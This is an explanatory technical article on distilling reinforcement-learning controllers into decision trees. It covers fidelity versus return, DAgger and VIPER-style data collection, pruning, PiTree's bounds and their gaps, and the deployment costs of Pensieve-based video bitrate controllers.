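# Deploying decision trees distilled from reinforcement learning controllers: networks, intensive care and industrial control

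## What a distilled tree controller is and what it is used for

A distilled tree controller is a decision tree that engineers train to copy the decisions of a neural network. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, has produced controllers that set the quality of streamed video, schedule traffic in data centres and play video games, often better than hand-written rules. But these networks are hard to deploy. A network may have millions of adjustable numbers, so it can be slow or too bulky for a phone or a network switch, and the person responsible for it cannot tell why it made a particular decision. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes network operators as afraid to use such systems for anything critical. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action, so it can run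 on almost any device and a person can follow its reasoning.

### Observation, action, reward

In a control problem, a controller observes the state of a system, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. It then observes the new state, and the cycle repeats. One example is the bitrate controller in a video player. A server stores the video in chunks of about four seconds, each at several bitrates, from blurry to sharp. Before each download, the controller observes how many seconds of video are in the buffer (downloaded but not yet watched) and how fast recent chunks arrived. Its action is to choose a bitrate for the next chunk. The reward rises with the bitrate and falls when playback stalls or the quality fluctuates. Pensieve, the neural bitrate controller that Meng and colleagues studied, chooses among six bitrates: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second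 (kbps).

A policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode, such as one viewing session. Learning algorithms usually shrink later rewards a little, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a method for turning game-playing networks into simpler models, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

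where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation is there because the same policy can meet different luck.

A neural network policy takes the observation as a row of numbers, transforms it through layers of weighted sums, and outputs a score for each action. Training adjusts the weights to make actions followed by a high return more likely. Even if the trained network exactly follows a rule such as "drop the quality when the buffer is low", no part of the network can be read as that rule.

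### A tree with three splits

A tree has cut-offs where the network has weights. By the definition in *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on tree policies for several controllers acting together, a tree divides up the space of inputs again and again, each time at a cut-off value on one input. Each of these tests is a split, and each end point is a leaf, which holds an action. Here is an invented bitrate controller with three splits:

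- Does the buffer hold less than 8 seconds?
  - If yes: is the throughput below 1,000 kbps? If yes, fetch 300 kbps. If no, fetch 1,200 kbps.
  - If no: is the throughput below 3,000 kbps? If yes, fetch 1,850 kbps. If no, fetch 4,300 kbps.

Suppose the buffer holds 12 seconds and recent chunks arrived at 3,400 kbps. The buffer is at least 8 seconds and the throughput is at least 3,000 kbps, so the player fetches the next chunk at 4,300 kbps. That chunk takes about five seconds to arrive and adds only four seconds of video, so the buffer shrinks by about a second. If the connection stays the same, the buffer drops below 8 seconds after four such chunks, and the player fetches the fifth at 1,200 kbps. The picture gets blurrier even though the connection hasn't changed. Because each action changes the states that come after it, a controller should be judged by its return rather than by the reward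 for any single step.

Reading the tree is enough to find a worse fault. With 10 seconds in the buffer and a connection of only 400 kbps, the tree selects a bitrate of 1,850 kbps. The chunk takes 18.5 seconds to arrive, so the video freezes for 8.5 seconds. The tree needs one more test for very slow connections, which anyone who can read it can add.

### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation produces a tree automatically, unlike the toy tree, which a person made up. Engineers run the trained network, called the teacher, and record what it observes and what it does. They pass the records to a standard tree-fitting algorithm, which looks for the splits that best reproduce the teacher's actions and produces the student tree. Better methods also record what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reaches. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani,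 Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an early and influential version whose method Meng and colleagues adopted for network controllers.

Even when the goal is a tree, it can help to train a network first, because networks may be easier to train. Bastani and colleagues build on the idea that this is the main reason networks do better, rather than an ability to represent policies that trees cannot. Meng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though only as a hypothesis. They compare training a large network to buying many lottery tickets and training a small model from scratch to buying one, meaning that the large network has more chances of finding a good solution.

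The natural way to score a copy is fidelity, the share of states in which student and teacher give the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{student}}(s) = \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\}$$

When the action is continuous, it is unreasonable to expect the student to match the teacher exactly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), where the teacher's action is a motor torque, instead uses the mean squared error and the correlation between the student's and teacher's outputs, and reports the student's return separately.

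### High fidelity, low return

A student's fidelity to its teacher and its performance should be judged separately. A student that matches its teacher on 99 of 100 video chunks has 99% fidelity, but if it picks 4,300 kbps for the remaining chunk when the buffer is nearly empty, the viewer gets a long freeze.

Bastani and colleagues prove a statement that shows exactly where the gap comes from. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the teacher would collect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return if action $a$ comes first and the teacher takes over afterwards. Then the return that the student gives up is

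$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, \pi_{\text{student}}(s_t))\right]$$

with the average running over the states that the *student* visits. Every disagreement has a price, and the total bill is what counts. Fidelity counts the disagreements and ignores the prices. The same authors construct a small artificial problem in which this goes as wrong as it can. One student differs from the teacher in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, and it collects nothing. Another differs in a fixed share of steps however long the episode is, and it collects almost everything the teacher does. Fidelity ranks the useless student first.

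A copy that agrees with its teacher more often can perform worse, and this happens outside constructed examples too. Qian and colleagues copied a neural policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, into a decision tree and into a logistic regression (a simple weighted formula for each action). The tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and kept 45.6% of its return, while the formula agreed in 73.0% and got 198.4%. The teacher in that test was one of the weaker ones, which left room for a copy to beat it, but the copy that agreed less often still got the higher return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), an earlier study on Atari games, reports a copy with 82.9% fidelity that played badly and one with 54.7% that outscored its teacher.

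### Running it, auditing with it, editing it

So which number matters? It depends on what the tree is for, and people want distilled trees for three quite different jobs.

The simplest use of a distilled tree is to run it in place of the network. The tree is faster and uses less memory, but it may earn a lower return. Fidelity hardly matters here, because a tree that often disagrees with its teacher but earns the same return is a good replacement. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, exported trees with 64 tests as ordinary Python programs, which took 79 microseconds per decision on average, against 466 for the neural networks. The same kind of tree took 236 microseconds inside a standard software library, so a good part of the speedup came from exporting the tree as plain Python.

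The performance lost in distillation varies a lot with the task. The 64-test trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games but failed to control two of the simulated walking robots. The Atari trees needed tests on the difference between two inputs, because trees that tested one input at a time performed far worse than the teachers. Larger trees also fall short on some tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees of up to 1,024 leaves roughly equalled their teachers on most tasks, but did far worse on two simulated robots and much better on LunarLander.

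That last result is useful for someone who wants to run the tree, but a problem for someone who wants to audit the network. In an audit, the network stays in service and the tree is a surrogate, used only as a readable account of the network, so fidelity is the measure that matters. A surrogate with 78% fidelity is wrong about the network in more than one state out of five, and one that clearly outscores the network evidently represents a different policy.

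An auditor also has to be able to read the tree, and published claims that this is possible deserve some suspicion. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) presents its trees as an audit trail for a controller's behaviour. Those trees have about 1,800 splits at a depth (the longest chain of questions) of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Since 4,200 splits are too many to read in full, an auditor is left with a tally of which inputs the splits use most and the option of tracing one decision at a time. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes following a single decision from understanding the whole policy. It estimates the first by the time a policy needs to compute an action and the second by the size of its code. Trees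 beat networks on the first measure, but a compact network can beat a tree with a similar number of parameters on the second. No human readers took part, so neither measure tests understanding directly.

The trees in the *ReShap* paper show that readability depends on more than the tree format. The LunarLander tree tests vertical velocity, then rotation, then vertical velocity again before firing the main engine, and a pilot could dispute that rule. The tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man explains very little, because it first tests whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81, and feature 13 is an unnamed number that a neural network computed from the screen. The paper also prints its trees only to three levels, while the fidelity scores are for the full trees.

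Editing is the most demanding use of a tree, because someone must understand the tree well enough to change it correctly. Only experiments with people can show whether they understand a tree that well. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted an agent's actions more accurately from a tree than from a description in words, yet they rated one version of the verbal description as more useful.

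Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, went on to let people edit the tree. Fifty participants played a cooking game with a machine teammate, ten in each of five set-ups. Seeing the teammate's tree brought no measurable gain in score over not seeing it. Being able to edit the tree between rounds helped in one of the two kitchens, where participants who already knew decision trees improved more. A neural teammate still scored significantly higher than every tree teammate in one kitchen, and higher than all but the editable one in the other. The trees began with two or three leaves, and the editor allowed no more than 16. The study therefore gives some support, from a small sample, to the idea that people can improve a controller by hand when the tree is tiny, but it did not test trees with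 hundreds of leaves.

### Trees that never had a teacher

Paleja and colleagues trained the teammates in the cooking game directly by reinforcement learning, so these were not distilled trees. Other researchers also train trees directly. For example, *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) grows a tree policy from scratch and is designed for users who want to keep adjusting it afterwards.

One reason to train a tree directly instead of distilling it from a teacher is what *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls information loss, the gap between the trained policy and the deployed policy. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), a network scored 256 on LunarLander, where 200 counts as solving the task. Trees distilled from it scored −197 at depth five and −150 at depth eight. A directly trained tree scored −57,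 which is better than both distilled trees but still a crash. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes a separate criticism, that the trees VIPER extracts are not the best possible for their size.

The distinction between fidelity and return matters most in medicine. Much of the work on intensive care fits a tree to hospital records of what clinicians did and how the patients fared, with no neural controller to copy. Fidelity to a teacher is then meaningless, so the tree has to be judged by its return, which researchers cannot measure by trying the policy out on patients.

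### How far a tree has got

To assess any of these trees, we need to know what the people responsible for the system gained, how much performance they gave up, and how close the evidence comes to real service. The evidence can come from four stages. In simulation, the controller runs against a model or a game. On a test bed, it runs on real equipment or in real software, but the researchers supply the traffic or the weather. In a live trial, it serves actual users, buildings or patients for a limited time and under supervision. As a product, it is in routine service and someone depends on it.

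Nearly all the figures above come from simulation, which Qian and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work. Meng and colleagues went further. They ran their trees in a browser's video player under recorded network conditions, with a loss in average quality of less than 0.6%, and put one tree on a network card. They did this on a test bed and left a trial in a production network to others.

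## Converting a trained controller into a tree

Metis, the conversion method of Meng and colleagues, starts with a trained network, the teacher. Engineers collect examples of the teacher's decisions, resample them so that situations where a mistake does more harm appear more often, grow a tree on the result, and prune it to a size that a person can read. Most of this recipe comes from VIPER. The Metis group, at Tsinghua University, also built PiTree, which converts only bitrate controllers. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning*, explain PiTree's data collection in more detail and try to prove how far a tree can differ from its teacher.

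### Collecting the teacher's decisions

The obvious way to get examples is to record only the teacher's own runs. Trying every possible state is infeasible. Pensieve, for example, observes 25 numbers, and ten levels of each would make 10²⁵ combinations, most of which never occur in video playback.

The obvious method, behaviour cloning, trains the tree on recordings of the teacher's decisions. It has a flaw that more recordings of the same kind do not fix. Suppose a good teacher keeps 15 to 25 seconds of video in the buffer, so its recordings contain almost no states with only three seconds. The student copies it well until it picks too high a bitrate for one chunk and the buffer drops to three seconds. The leaf that now applies was fitted to much fuller buffers, so the next choice is probably wrong too, and the buffer drains further. Testing the tree on held-out recordings of the teacher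 doesn't reveal the problem, because they also contain almost none of these states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let the student err with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the teacher visits. Then the total costs $C$ satisfy

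$$C(\text{student}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The student can make an error at each of $T$ steps with probability $\varepsilon$, and one error can affect up to $T$ steps, so the extra cost can reach $\varepsilon T^2$. PiTree's standard test clip has 49 chunks, so with an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can reach 24, about half the maximum possible cost. The bound is tight, meaning that a student does this badly on some problems.

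Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes who produces the states:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and keep the teacher's answers instead of the student's actions.
4. Add the new pairs to all the old ones, fit a new student to everything, and go back to step 2.

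If a student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that it visits *itself*, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 1$, the bound of 24 in the video example falls to 0.49. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

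The versions in use differ slightly in when the teacher takes control. Ross and colleagues let the teacher take some of the steps in early rounds, because the first students make mistakes that lead to states later students will never see. They add that the simplest version, with the teacher in control only in the first round, often works best. In Metis, Meng and colleagues have the network take over where the tree has left the network's path and record from there, until the tree stays close to that path. VIPER and PiTree leave the student in control for the whole run. This probably records more of the bad states an unaided tree reaches, because a teacher that takes over soon returns the system to familiar states.

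PiTree runs its student trees in a simulator that calculates download times and buffer levels chunk by chunk, which is much faster than simulating packets. Over 500 rounds, the tree's accuracy on its training data starts high, falls, then settles, because the first data sets are small enough for the tree to memorise. The longest conversion took 2.3 hours.

There is good evidence for letting the student generate states. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 simple policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks, to neural teachers. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both classic control problems and simulated robots. With the best collection method, the copies almost always matched their teachers on the easier control problems, but on average they still did worse than their teachers on the robots and the Atari games.

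This process requires a teacher that can output an action for any state and an environment where partly trained trees can fail safely. A video player simulator provides such an environment, unlike a set of hospital records.

### Drawing the costly states more often

Like fidelity, a tree-fitting algorithm counts disagreements and ignores their prices. Bastani and colleagues correct for this with the two quantities from their formula for lost return, $V$ and $Q$ (with stars there), which many reinforcement learning methods estimate anyway. Written out one step at a time, they are

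$$V(s) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi^*(s))\,V(s')$$

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The two formulas differ only in the action. Before fitting the tree, the algorithm draws a new data set from the collected one, and picks each pair with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

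The gap between a state's value $V$ and the value of its worst action is the loss from taking that action. For example, if $V = 10$ in a state with a nearly empty buffer and the worst action is worth 2, the gap is 8. If $V$ is also 10 in a state with a full buffer and a steady connection, but the worst action is worth 9.5, the gap is 0.5. The algorithm draws states in proportion to this gap, so it draws the first state 16 times as often as the second. The tree-fitting step still only counts errors, but an error in the first, more dangerous state now counts 16 times as much.

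The weights use the worst action because the algorithm sets them before there is a student. The exact loss from a mistake is $V(s)$ minus the $Q$ of the student's action, which isn't known yet. The worst action gives an upper limit that depends only on the state, but the limit is crude. A state whose three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 2 gets a weight of 8, although a tree is most likely to confuse the two good actions, which loses only 0.1. A state with actions worth 10, 6 and 6 gets a weight of only 4, although every possible mistake there loses 4.

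Some networks output only a probability for each action, not $Q$ values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$. The weight then depends on how small a probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which measures the network's confidence and not how harmful a wrong action would be. Kohler and colleagues did not use the weighting with these networks.

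The benefit of the weighting varies a lot. In the game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (splits and leaves together) for a tree that never lost a point, against 7,967 with plain DAgger. A tree that scored 20 out of 21 needed 127 nodes, against 3,459. Kohler and colleagues also found the weighted version best on Atari games, though with only five runs of each method. The effect was small for video in Metis, where the weighting improved quality of experience on 73% of the recorded network conditions, with a median gain of 1.5%. Meng and colleagues suggest that operators can skip it if they don't need the small gain. A plausible reason for the difference is that a bad bitrate choice usually does little harm, whereas in Pong a few moments decide every point.

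### Growing the tree and cutting it back

Metis, PiTree and VIPER all grow the tree with CART, the standard algorithm from the 1980s. CART starts with all the examples in one group. It tries every cut-off on every input, keeps the split that leaves two groups in which the teacher's actions agree most, and then does the same inside each group. It never revises an earlier split. It stops when every leaf contains a single action or the tree reaches a size limit. For Pensieve, the tree can have up to 1,000 leaves.

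Metis then applies cost-complexity pruning. The usual formula scores a tree $\mathcal{T}$ by

$$R_\alpha(\mathcal{T}) = R(\mathcal{T}) + \alpha\,|\mathcal{T}|$$

where $R(\mathcal{T})$ is the tree's error on the training examples, $|\mathcal{T}|$ is its number of leaves, and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf, which the engineer chooses. Consider a branch with five leaves that gets 0.2% of all examples wrong. Collapsing the branch into one leaf would raise that to 0.6%. The collapse saves four leaves and costs 0.4 percentage points, or 0.1 points per leaf, so the algorithm makes the cut whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.001. As $\alpha$ rises, the least useful branches go first. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* makes a virtue of this order by showing the successive trees, so that a reader can follow how a complicated one shrinks to a minimal form.

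In Metis, the tree distilled from Pensieve kept almost all of its quality when pruned to 200 leaves. This is possible because a sensible bitrate controller takes the same action across large regions of the state space. For example, it picks a low bitrate whenever both the buffer and the throughput are low. The earlier weighting also helps, because it makes the error $R(\mathcal{T})$ count mistakes more heavily in states where they do more harm, so pruning tends to keep the splits that handle those states.

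Some controllers output a number instead of picking from a list. In AuTO, a traffic scheduler for data centres, one network sets the thresholds of a switch's queues, and Meng and colleagues converted it into a regression tree. Such a tree chooses its splits to reduce the squared error and stores an average of the teacher's outputs in each leaf. These trees can grow large. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted one with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. They also built a three-node tree with small formulas in its leaves instead of constants, and it balanced a pole on a cart perfectly.

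PiTree uses squared error even though bitrates come from a list. It divides the squared gap between the student's and the teacher's bitrates by the squared width of the whole range, which is 4,000 kbps for the standard clip. If the teacher picks 1,200 kbps, the error is 0.026 for 1,850 kbps and 0.60 for 4,300 kbps, about 23 times as much. This gives some of the benefit of weighting without needing any $Q$ values, so the teacher doesn't have to be a network. Meng and colleagues also converted RobustMPC, which solves an optimisation problem for every chunk. Their method only needs a teacher that always picks the same bitrate in the same state. But the squared error ignores the buffer, so a jump to 4,300 kbps gets the same penalty whether the viewer has 30 seconds of video buffered or two.

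### Choosing the form of the tree

The number of leaves doesn't need to be chosen precisely. Meng and colleagues used 200 for Pensieve, which takes 25 inputs, and 2,000 for each of AuTO's two networks, which take 143 and 700. Accuracy stayed within 10% across trees with a few dozen to 5,000 leaves. In PiTree, 100 leaves were enough for Pensieve, while RobustMPC needed 500, and using many more only slowed learning. The number of inputs matters more. When Kohler and colleagues fitted a model to predict how long their best simple policies took per decision, the number of inputs carried 81% of the weight in the prediction. None of their policies could play Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

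Accuracy is also the wrong thing to tune on if the tree will run the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* instead judges its tree, which is at most seven questions deep, mainly on whether it kept the system balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive test episodes.

Memory makes a network harder to convert. Many networks have a recurrent layer, which carries numbers from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. A decision tree carries nothing between steps. Meng and colleagues conclude that trees cannot faithfully copy such networks, and they leave recurrent trees to future work.

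The usual substitute is a window, in which the tree receives the last several observations as separate inputs. Pensieve already works roughly like this, since its inputs include the throughput of past chunks. If a controller observes two numbers per step, a window of eight steps gives the tree 16 inputs, and it can then test whether delay was lower five steps ago than it is now. It can't react to anything older than the window. If a burst of congestion ended nine steps ago and the teacher is still acting cautiously because of it, the data will contain identical windows with different teacher actions, and no tree of any size can get both right. An engineer can lengthen the window, which adds inputs, or add a summary such as the number of steps since the last congestion. The summary would also be easier for a reader of the tree to follow.

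To label data for the student, a teacher with memory has to process the student's run in order from the beginning, because its output for a state depends on the steps that led there. Shuffling the states and querying the teacher on each one separately would give wrong labels.

Networks with recurrent memory have also been converted into trees. In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) distilled a congestion controller that had a recurrent layer and a separate memory for each connection, with what they call a negligible effect on quality.

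A controller can be converted into boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Boosting gives smoother outputs than a single tree of the same depth, but every decision must pass through all the trees. A hundred trees of depth four need 400 tests, compared with ten for a single tree of depth ten, and nobody can follow a decision that is the sum of a hundred small corrections. Boosting is a reasonable choice for a team that wants speed, but a poor one if the team wants to read the policy.

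The last choice is what a split may test. A plain split compares one input with a cut-off. A weighted-sum split (also called an oblique split) compares a combination of inputs with a cut-off, such as the current throughput minus the previous one. Checking whether a connection is getting faster takes one weighted-sum split, while a tree of plain splits has to approximate the same boundary with a staircase of tests on the two numbers. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof that a small tree with weighted-sum splits can always solve a certain family of mazes optimally. They also cite user studies in which people found plain trees easier to understand. In their own tests, no type of model was best on every task. A small network gave the best trade-off between score and simplicity on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong.

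### PiTree's two bounds

Operators might accept a converted controller more readily if someone could prove a limit on how badly it copies. Meng and colleagues offer two such limits for PiTree. One concerns the root-mean-square gap between the student's bitrates and the teacher's over a video of $T$ chunks. Among the trees from the successive rounds, they argue, at least one satisfies

$$\text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{\frac{1+\log T}{T}}\;(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

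where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest bitrates. For the 49-chunk clip the square root is 0.32, which allows a typical error of about 1,260 kbps. That is more than the step from 1,850 to 2,850 kbps, so even a valid guarantee of this size would not reassure many operators. The errors they measured were under 0.1 of the range, or less than 400 kbps.

The other limit concerns the tree after conversion, when it runs on its own. With high probability, and given enough training rounds, some tree in the sequence satisfies

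$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi}}\left[\ell(\hat\pi(s);\pi^*(s))\right] \le \varepsilon_M + O(1/T)$$

The left side is the average squared error in the states that the tree $\hat\pi$ itself reaches, $\varepsilon_M$ is the training loss, and the last term shrinks as videos get longer. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $T$.

Both results assume a deterministic teacher and a squared-error loss, and PiTree has both. Their proofs also use theorems about learning in rounds that require the loss to be strongly convex. Roughly, this means that a blend of two candidates must have a lower loss than the average of their two losses. The proofs show that this holds for bitrates, where the midpoint of two values is also a number. But the algorithm chooses between trees, and there is no tree of the same size halfway between two trees. Bastani and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that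 the loss for decision trees is not convex and that DAgger's guarantees therefore do not carry over, and they described their own use of the procedure as a heuristic.

The proof of the first formula has another gap. One step sets the loss of the best single bitrate to zero, which assumes that one fixed bitrate can match the teacher on every chunk. Suppose the teacher fetches odd-numbered chunks at 300 kbps and even-numbered ones at 4,300 kbps. A tree with one leaf always outputs the same bitrate, so its error is at least about 0.5 of the range, but the formula gives an upper limit of 0.32. The formula leaves out the number of leaves, which a correct bound would have to include.

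The second formula does depend on the tree, through the training loss. But the theorem behind it assumes that the student trains and runs in the same system, while Meng and colleagues introduce it for cases where online conditions differ from the simulation. Neither formula limits the loss in quality of experience. The evidence that PiTree works comes from measurements, which show an average quality loss of less than 3%, including when the test networks differed from the training ones.

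### Why not train a tree directly?

According to Meng and colleagues, a tree trained from scratch rarely performs as well as one distilled from a network. Besides their lottery-ticket analogy, they suggest a more mechanical reason. A network learns through millions of tiny adjustments to its weights, but a tree can't learn this way because changing which input a split tests is an abrupt change. Methods that revise a tree as data arrive also need enormous amounts of data. The PiTree paper adds that trees learn well from labelled examples, which a control problem lacks until a teacher supplies them.

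Bastani and colleagues have the clearest evidence for this view. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they compared VIPER with an older method that refits a tree policy at every learning step. After 200,000 practice runs, the older method scored 104.3 out of 200. VIPER scored 200 with a tree of three nodes, which is a single question with two answers. Learning the tree directly therefore failed to find a perfect policy even though a very small tree could represent one.

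Improved methods now use differentiable trees, which replace each yes-or-no test with a degree of yes so that the tree can be trained by gradient descent, as networks are. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) explains that training these trees can be unstable, because when all the splits learn at once, a change near the top alters what every split below it receives. To avoid this, the paper builds the tree step by step and lets it grow unevenly. With enough splits (the trees had between 3 and 31), the uneven trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. This method still copies a teacher, but the instability is also a problem when trees are trained directly, without one. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) belongs to the same line of work and uses splits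 that test a weighted sum of inputs.

Other researchers avoid the adjustments. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) starts from an explicit model of the decision problem and, without a neural teacher, uses templates to reason about whole sets of trees at once. It also describes an earlier approach that rewrites the problem so that every policy for the new version corresponds to a tree for the original. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then search among trees.

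So the answer from 2020 was too broad, at least for small trees. For example, a directly trained LunarLander tree outscored the distilled ones, though none of those trees landed safely. These newer comparisons mostly involve games, small control problems and trees with a few dozen splits, far smaller than the trees of 200 to 2,000 leaves that Metis uses. Conversion also still has a practical advantage for anyone who already has a good network. Pensieve takes at least four hours to train and AuTO eight, but Metis turns either of them into a tree in under 40 seconds, so an engineer can try twenty tree sizes in a quarter of an hour.

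## Replacing a video player's bitrate controller with a tree

A bitrate controller has to run on whatever device the viewer owns, which may be a cheap phone or an old television, so engineers have a strong reason to keep it small. Most of their work copies Pensieve, which three researchers at MIT built in 2017.

### Why the choice of bitrate is hard

In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) describe four difficulties in choosing a bitrate. Connection speed changes, and on mobile networks the player predicts it badly. Viewers want a sharp picture, no freezes and steady quality, and these goals conflict. Each choice also limits later ones. The player has only a few bitrates to choose from. On a 1,700 kbps connection, for example, it can fetch 1,200 kbps and leave nearly a third of the capacity unused, or fetch 1,850 kbps and lose about a third of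 a second of buffer with every chunk.

Older controllers handle this with hand-written rules, some based only on the buffer and some only on recent throughput. RobustMPC, the strongest of the older controllers in the Pensieve tests, predicts throughput, lowers the prediction according to its recent errors, and picks the best plan for the next five chunks. With six bitrates there are 6⁵ = 7,776 plans, and Mao and colleagues' version tried them all before every chunk. RobustMPC can be too cautious. On an artificial connection that averaged about 4,500 kbps but fluctuated a lot, its estimate hovered around 2,000 kbps, so it never reached the high bitrates even though the buffer kept filling.

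### Pensieve's inputs and its score

Pensieve replaces the rules with a neural network. Its 25 inputs are the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates, the buffer level, the number of chunks left, and the bitrate of the last chunk. The network outputs a probability for each bitrate. It was trained in a simulator that can simulate 100 hours of video in ten minutes.

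The reward during training is the quality of experience (QoE), which for a video of $N$ chunks is

$$\text{QoE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} q(R_n) - \mu \sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \left|q(R_{n+1}) - q(R_n)\right|$$

Here $R_n$ is the bitrate of chunk $n$, $q$ converts a bitrate into a quality score, $T_n$ is how many seconds the video freezes while chunk $n$ downloads, and $\mu$ is the penalty per second of freezing. The last sum penalizes every change in quality.

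In the simplest version, $q(R)$ is the bitrate in megabits per second and $\mu$ is 4.3, so a one-second freeze cancels the points from a chunk at the top bitrate. Suppose the player goes up from 1,850 to 2,850 kbps and later comes back down. Each chunk at the higher bitrate adds one extra point and each change subtracts one, so the move raises the total score only if it lasts at least three chunks.

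There are two other versions. One takes the logarithm of the bitrate, so a step up from 300 kbps counts for more than a step up from 2,850. The other favours high definition. It scores the six bitrates 1, 2, 3, 12, 15 and 20, and subtracts 8 for each second the video is frozen.

The high-definition score rewards planning far ahead. On one recorded mobile connection, Pensieve fetched chunks at 300 kbps to fill the buffer, then switched directly to 1,850 kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. RobustMPC, which plans only five chunks ahead, kept a medium-sized buffer and stayed below high definition.

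On recorded broadband and 3G connections not used in its training, Pensieve beat the best earlier controllers by 12% to 25% on average. On broadband with the simplest score, the margin over RobustMPC was 15.5%. Pensieve also came within 9.6% to 14.3% of a hypothetical controller that knows future throughput exactly. Mao and colleagues left out connections that averaged 6,000 kbps or more, because the best choice on a fast line is often the top bitrate. The gain therefore applies to viewers with slow or unsteady connections.

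### What a network costs in a web page

Mao and colleagues ran Pensieve on a separate server. Before each chunk, the player sent its observations to the server and got a bitrate back. This round trip lowered the high-definition score by only about 1% when it took 20 milliseconds and by 3.5% when it took 100.

This arrangement is expensive. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *PiTree* that such a server could answer between 20 and 1,000 requests per second per processor core, depending on the controller. They estimated that YouTube has about 40 million viewers at any moment. If each player sends one request per four-second chunk, that makes ten million requests a second, which takes between 10,000 and 500,000 cores. At their price of $0.188 an hour for a four-core machine, that costs roughly $340,000 to $17 million a month. They call YouTube an extreme case, but even a much smaller service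 would have to pay for servers that only choose bitrates.

The other option is to send the controller to the viewer's browser. The main drawback of a neural network is then its download size. In the PiTree tests, including Pensieve increased the web page from 381 to 1,750 kilobytes, which adds about ten seconds of loading on a 1,200 kbps connection. RobustMPC adds almost nothing to the page, but it is slow. Meng and colleagues measured about a second per decision for the original controllers in the browser, and on weak devices RobustMPC can take longer to make a decision than a video chunk takes to play.

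These tests used the full-size network, which slightly favors the tree. The Pensieve paper reports that a network half as wide had a high-definition score of 5.496, against 5.489 for the standard one. Halving the width cuts the number of weights to roughly a quarter. Mao and colleagues had also suggested compressing the network for use inside players. A smaller network would still be a much bigger download than a tree, but the wait would be shorter than ten seconds.

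### PiTree's tests

PiTree converts the controllers RobustMPC, Pensieve and HotDASH into decision trees. HotDASH extends Pensieve with a second network. Meng and colleagues rewrote each tree as JavaScript conditional statements and put it into dash.js, an open-source video player. They played a standard 193-second clip over connections emulated from 460 recordings of Norwegian 3G, 264 of American broadband and 428 from an earlier bitrate project called Oboe.

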